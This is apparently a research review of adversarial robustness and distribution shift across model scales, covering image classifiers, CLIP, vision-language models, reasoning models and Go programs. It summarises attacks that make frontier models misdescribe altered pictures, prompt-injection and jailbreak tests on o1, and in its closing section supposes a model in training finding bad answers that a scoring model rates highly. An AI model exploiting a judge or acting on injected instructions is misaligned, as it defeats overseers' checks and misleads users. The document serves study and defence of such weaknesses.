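Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect adversarial examples to errors on noisy images. Their argument starts with a flat boundary at distance d from an image. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves the image in thousands of directions at once, but only movement towards the boundary can cause an error. That movement has a standard deviation of σ, however many dimensions there are. The error rate under noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and so

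d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. In a 32×32 colour image, the typical length of the noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. For a 224×224 photograph, the typical length is 39, but the nearest error is still 0.23 away. An error rate that seems harmless therefore puts an adversarial example well within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

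Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a picture of a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

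The noise experiments by Sutton and colleagues also fit the formula better than they first seem to. Far more CIFAR-10 images failed than would with a flat boundary, but when failures are this rare, a small difference in the distance to the boundary changes their rate enormously. If all the images were equally sensitive, the observed failure rate would match a flat boundary at 0.63 times the attack's length.

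If noise around an image causes errors at a rate μ below 50%, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. This limit follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and a flat boundary reaches it exactly. The networks in the study were already close to the limit, so the only way to move errors much further from noisy images is to reduce the error rate.

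Lowering the error rate on noisy images improves robustness slowly. With noise of σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.48. Even moderately low error rates are hard to reach. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15, it correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

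The theorem, however, covers noisy images and not the clean originals. A network could in principle have no errors within a wide margin of any clean image and still fail on noisy ones. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues comes close to this: Ford and colleagues found that it resisted small changes without doing better on noisy digits. The link is also weaker for other kinds of shifted image. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

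If this argument is right, larger networks should improve only to the extent that they make fewer errors under noise, and a large reduction in those errors would only slightly increase the distance to the nearest error.

### Too few training images

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning. In their model, each image is a list of d numbers. One class is scattered around a centre θ and the other around −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every number. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and σ is proportional to the fourth root of d. They showed that:

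- One labelled example is enough to reach 99% accuracy on unaltered images.
- If an attacker can change every number by up to ε, a learner with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples does essentially no better under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer. This holds for every learning algorithm.
- About ε²√d examples are enough for 99% accuracy under attack, if ε is small.

The last two results leave out constant factors, so they don't give an exact number of images. The factor √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

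A numerical example shows where the extra examples are needed. Let d be 3,072, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ be 3. The simplest classifier uses a single example as its weights, w, and labels a new image x by the sign of w·x. For an image of the same class, this sum has a mean of about 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 530, so it is almost never negative. But w also contains the noise from that one example, which strengthens an attack that shifts every entry of x by ε against the sign of the matching entry of w. With ε = 0.5, this attack lowers the sum by about 3,900 and changes the label of more than 90% of images. If w is the average of ten examples, most of its noise cancels out. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 1,750, to a mean of about 1,300 with a standard deviation of about 230, and nearly every image keeps its correct label.

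Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows a similar shortage. Schmidt and colleagues found that a wide ResNet learned to classify the attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right. On MNIST the gap was small. They explain the difference with a second model of the data, in which every pixel is either black or white. In this model, a classifier that first applies a cut-off to each pixel needs no more examples for robust learning than for standard learning. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had learned such cut-offs.

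The theorem describes two simple clouds of points, and photographs may behave differently. The scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues also suggests that the number of images is no longer the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. It predicts that a large network trained on 100 million generated images would still have most of its loss even with unlimited images from the same generator.

Of the five explanations, this one gives the most reason to hope that scale will reduce these errors. In the Gaussian model, averaging enough unaltered examples produces a robust classifier without adversarial training. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) add that the number of parameters also matters, citing geometric results in which a classifier needs more parameters for its output to change only slowly as the input changes.

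### Simple clues and textures

Standard training can also lead a network to ignore most of an image. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs into single pictures, each belonging to one of two classes. In the training data, the class could be identified from either half. They trained four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and then replaced one half of each test picture with a half from a random class.

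Randomising the photograph left the networks' AUROC at 100%, but randomising the digit made their scores useless, even though the photograph alone would have been enough to tell the classes apart. The networks had relied only on the digits, and the result was the same for three different pairs of classes.

The loss function helps explain this. Once a network uses the digits to classify the training images with near-total confidence, the loss and its gradient are close to zero, so further training teaches it almost nothing about the photographs. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with ten classes, always pairing the same digit with the same class of photograph, and the network again relied mainly on the digits. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) weakened this preference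 by adding a training term that encourages a network to keep its features recoverable from its output, which led it to use the photographs as well.

Real photographs also contain simple clues, such as texture. Geirhos and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. People mostly go by shape. The same network design learned to use shape when the team trained it on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with repainted textures. Ford and colleagues note that this training also moderately improved accuracy on all the standard corruptions.

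Shortcuts explain errors on shifted images well. A clue that works in one collection of images can be missing or misleading in another, and noise or blur can destroy texture while leaving shape intact. Shortcuts explain attacks less completely, because a simple clue isn't necessarily fragile. For example, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't turn a handwritten 0 into a 1. The joined pictures are also an extreme case, since the digits predicted the class perfectly. Few clues in photographs are that reliable, so a network gains more from learning several.

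Training a larger network on the same pictures would reward using the digits just as much, and ResNet-50 is already far larger than the task requires. Training on pictures in which the digit is sometimes wrong should help much more.

### Features stored in overlapping directions

The newest explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 500 units can represent 500 features in directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can hold many more by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Reading off feature j then gives

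aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ) over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features.

Suppose 99 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. If an ordinary image contains three of them at a strength of 1, the interference is at most 0.3, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker can activate all 99 at a strength of 0.1 each, with signs that make the effects add up. The interference is then 99 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.99, about the same as the signal from feature j itself at a strength of 1. Small effects add up as in the linear example, but inside the network.

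Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in a standard network as in an adversarially trained one.

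The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody knows how to control the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The reconstructions were better for adversarially trained ResNet-18s than for a standard one, which suggests that the adversarially trained networks' features overlap less. PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while one-step attacks raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge that they can't tell from their experiments how much of the vulnerability it explains.

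Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues ran a stricter test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). They calculated the best attack on small artificial networks using only the overlaps between features, and PGD found nearly the same attack (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the networks had enough units to keep all classes separate, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Overlap also explained why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data forced separate networks into the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangements were free to differ.

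Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and forced the features through a narrow layer just before the class scores. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also shifts the scores of the other eight classes. The researchers measured how closely these shifts matched the overlaps in the last layer.

| Units in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Correlation between overlaps and side effects |
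|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Overlap predicts the attacks very well with two units for ten classes, but it predicts little with ten units, which is closer to an ordinary network. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as a stronger penalty on large weights squeezed the features into fewer dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that these measurements are limited to overlaps between classes in the last layer and don't cover overlaps between features in earlier layers.

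Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with the fragile patterns described by Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy network with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training always discarded exactly the 70 weak ones. The network then had fewer features to store, so they overlapped less. However, the set-up made this outcome likely, because the attack budget was at least roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take, and no network could have protected those features. Elimadi also notes that the network reconstructed its input rather than classifying it.

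### Which explanations depend on size?

The table groups the explanations by cause. Bugs have their own row because overfitting to wrong labels is a separate cause.

| Explanation | Cause of the errors | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training images | Little data | More images |
| Bugs from overfitting | Little data and wrong labels | More and cleaner data, or shorter training |
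| Overlapping features | Too few units for the number of features | Wider layers, or fewer features |
| Predictive patterns that people do not use | Training method and images | Training that penalises fragile patterns |
| Shortcuts | Training method and images | Images in which the shortcut fails |
| Noise and distance | Input space, and any remaining errors under noise | An error rate under noise very close to zero |

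If these errors came only from a shortage of data, larger systems trained on far more images should mostly stop making them. If the cause is the training method or the input space, larger systems should still make these errors, although less often where better accuracy or more varied images help.

Superposition could increase or decrease in larger networks, which have more units but may also learn more features. In two examples from Stevinson and colleagues, the larger model is more crowded, as measured crudely by the number of possible outputs per unit. An ImageNet ResNet-18 has 512 units in its last layer for 1,000 classes, or about two classes per unit. The language model Llama 3 8B has 4,096 units for more than 128,000 possible pieces of text, or about 31 per unit.

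Small size can't be the whole cause, because some experiments changed what a network relied on without changing its size. Geirhos and Michaelis's team got a ResNet-50 to rely on shape instead of texture by changing the training images. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to make a wide ResNet far more robust, with the same design and photographs.

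## Which failures shrink in larger models?

Errors on shifted images shrink the most in larger models, mainly because those models train on more varied pictures. The little evidence on unknown-class images suggests a modest improvement. Adversarial attacks still work against larger models. In tests from October 2026, slightly altered pictures made GPT-5 describe a different scene in 93% of trials, although the attacker never queried GPT-5 while making them. Adversarial training and longer reasoning make attacks harder but don't prevent them.

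A larger model usually also has more training data, a newer design and a different training method, so a comparison of two models can't show whether size or another factor made the difference. The most informative studies hold the other factors fixed or use families of models that differ mainly in size.

### CLIP and the variety of its training images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million captioned pictures. Training adjusts the networks to produce similar outputs for a picture and its own caption, and different outputs for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, the user supplies a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the phrase that matches best, without needing labelled examples of the classes.

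Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a new ImageNet test set, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP models are therefore about 6 points more accurate on the new images than other models with the same accuracy on the old ones. This difference is called effective robustness, and years of work on training methods had produced almost no gains in it.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of captions in training, the use of phrases in testing, and the loss function. Earlier experiments had shown that the number of images doesn't affect effective robustness if their source stays the same. CLIP's developers had also found that the size and design of the network made no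 difference.

To test whether captions make models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one ResNet-50 on these pictures with the captions, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same pictures with ordinary class labels. The captions added no robustness, and the CLIP-style models stayed roughly on the line of ordinary ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues also took 15 million other captioned pictures, replaced the captions with the class names found in them, and trained a classifier without a language model. It was about as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures. Only a change in the training images produced large gains in effective robustness. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) likewise found that the choice of training data can raise or lower the effective robustness of CLIP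 models.

The gain is also easy to lose. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the gain almost vanished after the developers fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using all of ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose, but average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly.

CLIP does well on shifted images partly because its training data included similar ones. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) compares CLIP models trained only on natural photographs with models trained on the same number of images from an ordinary web collection, about a tenth of which were drawings, paintings and other renditions. The models trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions at every dataset size tested. Replacing some of their photographs with renditions restored most of the lost accuracy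 and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. Sketches are therefore out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but much less so for CLIP.

### A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters

ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, is the largest pure image network in these comparisons. Google researchers trained it on about 4 billion images. It has about 80 times as many parameters as WRN-70-16 and 2,000 times as many as ResNet-18. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) compares it with ViT-L, which has about 300 million parameters, after both had further training on ImageNet. Plex-L is a ViT-L with two additions meant to improve its confidence estimates. One is an efficient form of averaging over several networks.

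| Model | Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images | Calibration error on the same images | AUROC, ImageNet against scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 70.1% | 5 points | 83% |
| Plex-L | 71.3% | 2 points | 83% |
| ViT-22B | 83.7% | 1 point | 88% |

The error rate on corrupted images falls by almost half, from 29.9% to 16.3%. Confidence also matches accuracy better, though Plex-L gets most of that improvement without being much larger.

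ViT-22B relies on shape far more than smaller networks do. In pictures where shape and texture conflict, most image networks follow the shape in only 20 to 30% of their decisions. One version of ViT-22B does so in 87%, the highest figure for any image model at the time. People do so in 96%. But ViT-22B also had far more training data than most of the others, and Geirhos and Michaelis's team had already made a ResNet-50 rely on shape by changing only its training pictures. The result shows that a very large network can lose most of its preference for texture, but its size may not be the cause.

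### Corrupted and unusual pictures in multimodal models

Most of the leading AI models now accept pictures as well as text. In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the user's question. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models of this kind with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It applied 49 types of change to the pictures, most of them at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. The table shows results for nine models on 869 multiple-choice questions that mostly require looking at the picture. The average loss is calculated from two figures that the paper reports for each model.

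| Model | Clean accuracy | Average loss over 133 settings | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 88.4% | 1.9 points | 26.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 90.2% | 2.5 points | 30.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 29.4 points |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 86.3% | 3.5 points | 30.5 points |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 89.1% | 3.3 points | 31.7 points |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 86.6% | 2.7 points | 29.4 points |
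| Molmo2, 4 billion | 88.5% | 2.4 points | 33.1 points |
| Molmo2, 8 billion | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 33.9 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 85.3% | 2.8 points | 32.1 points |

The average losses are small compared with the 26 points that a standard DenseNet loses on CIFAR-10-C, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Many of the 133 settings are mild, and the models answer about 40% of the questions correctly without seeing any picture, which limits how far accuracy can fall.

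The largest losses are much more serious, and they don't shrink with size. They come mainly from resampling the picture or stretching it elastically. Turning a picture upside down costs 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours costs 10.1. A mild glass-blur effect costs 8.1 points, while a severe reduction in brightness, which looks much worse to a person, costs 1.6. Saxena and colleagues suspect that vision transformers are sensitive to changes within the small square patches into which they divide a picture. (Some of these changes can also alter the right answer, for example to a question about what is on the left.)

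Within the Qwen family, the 30-billion-parameter model makes the fewest errors on changed pictures, with a mean corruption error of 63% relative to Gemma. Its error rate on clean pictures is also 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so its advantage over Gemma comes from general accuracy. It is also an imperfect test of size, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

*BRUCE* (2026) compares models of a wider range of sizes on corrupted scientific images. InternVL2.5, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion, were among the most robust. Models with high accuracy on clean images were not always robust.

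Pictures can also be unusual in content. *CDH-Bench* (2026) pairs pictures that contradict common sense with similar ordinary ones, and nearly all the models it covers, including frontier models, were less accurate on the strange pictures. Accuracy usually fell more on multiple-choice questions, which included the ordinary answer as an option, than on yes-or-no questions. This resembles the shortcut learning of small networks, except that the misleading clue is the model's general knowledge. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models including GPT-4.1 coped fairly well with objects in the wrong setting, but most scored close to chance when an object had an impossible function or was in an impossible state.

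Some errors on pictures have little to do with distribution shift. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models in July on tasks such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. A model that can't do a task on clean pictures has little accuracy to lose on changed ones, so low clean accuracy may hide a lack of robustness.

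### Unknown classes

The AUROC column in the ViT-22B table is the most direct evidence on unknown classes. ViT-L gives a photograph of a scene a higher score than an ImageNet picture in 17% of pairs, and ViT-22B does so in 12%. ViT-22B therefore orders about 30% fewer pairs wrongly, with roughly 70 times as many parameters and much more data. The two methods added in Plex-L improved calibration but left AUROC at 83%, whereas ViT-22B reached 88%.

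The 88% can't be compared with the AUROC of about 91% that small CIFAR-10 networks reach on distant images, because the ImageNet task is harder. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of which appear in photographs of scenes. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* also uses only one unfamiliar dataset for this test and doesn't report FPR95, which was often poor for small networks even when their AUROC looked good.

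Unlike a ten-class network, a vision-language model that answers in free text can write that it doesn't recognise something, but it may not do so. The multiple-choice results in *CDH-Bench* suggest that a list of plausible options leads models towards a wrong one, much as a fixed set of classes does.

### Attacks on the pictures given to frontier models

Outsiders can't see the parameters of the leading commercial models, so they must use other networks to make adversarial pictures. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used eight large public image encoders, including several versions of CLIP. For each of 100 pairs of pictures, they altered the first to try to make a model describe the second, which is harder than causing just any error. An automatic judge compared the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the second one. People who checked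 300 of the results agreed with the judge 94% of the time.

Without querying the models beforehand, the attack succeeded on 93% of pictures with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A version that first queried the target model did slightly better. The table shows how success depends on the budget.

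| Largest change per colour value | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The rates in the last row fall to 45%, 40% and 11% if the judge requires a closer match between the model's description and the attacker's chosen scene (a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.3). Many of the successes counted at 0.3 were therefore only partial matches.

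Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, but the new attack still succeeded on 64% of the pictures, compared with 9% and 20% for two earlier methods at the same budget. As with small networks, a low success rate may only mean that nobody has found a good attack yet. Someone with access to the model's parameters could do at least as well as these attackers.

Size alone doesn't seem to protect open models either. The attack succeeded on 53% of pictures with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and on 72% with the 7-billion one. With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. The attack may also succeed less often on the smaller model because that model describes all pictures less precisely, including the attacker's.

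*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests a simpler task, in which models decide whether a picture and a text match after both have been attacked. Its strongest attack succeeded on 68.8% of pairs with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and 70.6% with the 7-billion-parameter version. Among OpenAI's models, the generation made more difference than the size. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time with both GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, but 33% with GPT-5 nano and 47% with GPT-5 mini, so the larger GPT-5 model was easier to fool.

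Adversarial training still works at larger sizes. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 2024 with about 1 billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. Its accuracy is 83.9% on clean images and 71% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The second figure is about 9 points higher than that of the most robust ImageNet network in the RobustBench ranking. Its developers increased both the data and the size of the network, but neither increase would be likely to produce such a result without attacks during training.

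Vision-language models can also use encoders of this kind to process images. According to *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), models built on them lose less accuracy on corrupted images than models built on earlier robust encoders, for every type of corruption tested. This is more encouraging than the results for small networks, where adversarial training sometimes reduced accuracy on corrupted images. However, the comparison is with other robust encoders, so it doesn't show an advantage over standard ones.

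### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their developers can make them write more. This adds computation without changing the parameters. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the added computation makes o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They used no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't tell the models what kind of attack to expect.

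In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker might try to make the model answer 42, or give the correct answer plus one. In another set, the model answered a question from a web page into which the attacker had inserted instructions. For most of these tasks, the attack's success rate approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. Some attacks also failed when the model reasoned very little, because it couldn't work out what the attacker wanted, so their success rate rose with more reasoning before it fell.

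More reasoning helped less reliably when the rules were ambiguous. In tests of whether models would refuse harmful requests, an automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mostly to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, since many rewritten requests were no longer clear violations. Human testers, however, needed an average of 11 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed.

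Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on images that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. The same images had fooled GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, 45% of the time. More reasoning consistently raised o1's accuracy on them, but it also raised accuracy on the unaltered versions, so part of the gain is general skill. The images weren't designed to fool o1, so they are a weak test of its worst case.

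*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that, despite the gain, o1 remained far less accurate on the same altered images than on clean ones, and was less robust than open vision-language models with adversarial training. In a second experiment, an open model without such training described the images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified them from the descriptions alone. Giving Claude more time to reason didn't help. If the open model's encoder has already encoded a cat as a dog, the description contains no information that Claude could use to correct the error.

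The October 2026 attacks are consistent with this. They succeeded on 60% of pictures when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used extended reasoning and on 64% when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. They succeeded on 81% against OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model than o1.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, if the attacker couldn't see the intermediate steps. When the attacker could see them, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

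### Language models from 8 million to 14 billion parameters

The clearest measurements of the effect of size alone come from text models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested ten Pythia models, which have the same design and training data and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Most tasks had two possible answers, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. The main attack adds ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of the input and uses gradients to choose them, which makes it similar to the attacks on images. The researchers counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

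Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. For film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. For spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. The spam result is especially informative because the smallest model already classified 98% of ordinary emails correctly, so larger models had almost no room to improve on them. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Differences between sizes were smaller in the Qwen family.

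The one exception was a test of refusing harmful requests, in which larger Qwen models were consistently more robust. Those models had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues think larger models learn more from it. Results vary in other studies of refusals. Zaremba and colleagues cite a comparison in which models with more training computation were less robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) finds that attacking larger models takes more computation, but that the models are not correspondingly more robust.

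Adversarial training had a much larger and more regular effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example takes more computation to process. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues), an earlier version of the study, notes that a small model with adversarial training is more robust than a large one without it.

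Larger models also resisted a slightly different attack better. When the attacker put the added tokens nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones kept less. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning.

### Who gains more from extra computation?

Howe and colleagues also asked how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie near a straight line, which corresponds to

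A = k · Dˢ,

where D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's, and s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, both sides would have to double their spending together. Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 for every model size they studied. With s = 0.5, for example, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. For a given model, then, the attacker gains more from extra computation.

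The constant k rises as models get larger, so an attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of defence. If this trend continued, attacking a large adversarially trained model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but no model in the study had reached that point. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it usually does outside a laboratory.

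### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go tests whether failures shrink with greater ability, rather than greater size. KataGo, the strongest open Go program, plays far better than any person, although its networks are small compared with language models. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. Amateurs can defeat this program. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring because KataGo detects the danger too late. Searching more continuations before each move makes KataGo stronger, but the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

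Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was extra training on positions like those in the attack. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns to improve against each other. The third was replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defence. In the table, the number in brackets is how many positions the defended program examined per move.

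| Defence | Wins by the original attacker | Wins by new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (4,096) | – |
| Training on similar positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096) |
| The same, to May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | – | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

The defences protect KataGo from attackers it has trained against, but new attackers can still beat it. After the nine rounds of training, it lost only a few percent of games to the old attackers. A new attacker then won 81% of games, using less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. That attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched more, at 4,096 positions. Another attacker, which used 26% as much computation as the defended program, still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions.

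Most of the new attacks used the same kind of ring, with small changes to its size or the stones inside it. People find these versions about equally easy to avoid. KataGo had evidently learned to recognise particular examples of the trap but not the general rule, even though it lost the game each time it made the mistake. The transformer lost too, so the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program mostly plays against copies of itself and may never reach the positions that would expose the error.

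### The trends by type of failure

| Failure | Trend in larger models | Strength of the evidence | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on newly collected photographs and drawings | Shrink with more varied training images; size alone adds little | Strong, from controlled experiments | 2024 |
| Errors on corrupted images | Lower on average, but no clear trend in the largest losses between 4 and 30 billion parameters | Moderate; data and design also differ | August 2026 |
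| Errors on pictures that contradict common sense | Persist in nearly all models tested | Moderate; few comparisons by size | November 2026 |
| Confidence on unknown-class images | Separates them somewhat better | Weak; one comparison, in which data also changed | 2023 |
| Adversarial images, no known defence | No reliable improvement | Moderate; sizes of the leading models are secret | October 2026 |
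| Adversarial images, with adversarial training | Improve when size and data grow together | Moderate | 2024 |
| Adversarial text, no adversarial training | Depends on the task | Strong up to 14 billion parameters | June 2026 |
| Adversarial text, with adversarial training | Larger models learn from fewer examples, but attackers still gain more from extra computation | Moderate; mostly two-answer tasks | 2025 |
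| Traps in Go | Persist at superhuman ability, and new versions beat all three defences | Strong for KataGo | 2024 |

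## Does this evidence justify concern about much larger systems?

Results from small classifiers justify some concerns about much larger systems better than others. Concern about deliberate attacks has the most support, because researchers have since made similar attacks work on leading models. Accidents in unfamiliar conditions are a reasonable concern wherever an error does harm before anyone can correct it. The results also lend some support to the worry that an AI system could exploit flaws in a model that judges its work, if its training searches hard enough to find them. They are only weak evidence that a large system will learn the wrong goal, since an image classifier doesn't pursue goals.

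### Four concerns

| Concern | Example in a large system | Nearest result from small classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in unfamiliar conditions | A driving system misreads a road layout that was missing from its training data | Error rates rise from about 5% to about 30% under noise, blur and fog |
| Deliberate attack | Someone alters a picture so that an assistant acts on a false description of it | Small changes to the pixels reduce accuracy to almost zero |
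| Exploiting a judge | A model in training finds bad answers that a scoring model rates highly | A search finds static that a network labels as a digit with 99.99% confidence |
| Wrong goal | A system pursues something that matched its developers' wishes only during training | A network learns to rely on one half of a picture and ignores the other |

An answer to one concern may leave the others untouched. A filter that blocks malicious pictures, for example, does nothing about fog.

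### From a small network to a large one

König and colleagues borrow a checklist from the social sciences for judging whether an experiment supports a claim about a model too expensive to experiment on. It has four parts:

- **Statistical validity:** the estimate is reliable despite the limited sample.
- **Internal validity:** the measured difference really has the claimed cause.
- **External validity:** the effect also holds for the system of interest, such as a much larger one.
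- **Construct validity:** the experiment measures the thing that the research question is about.

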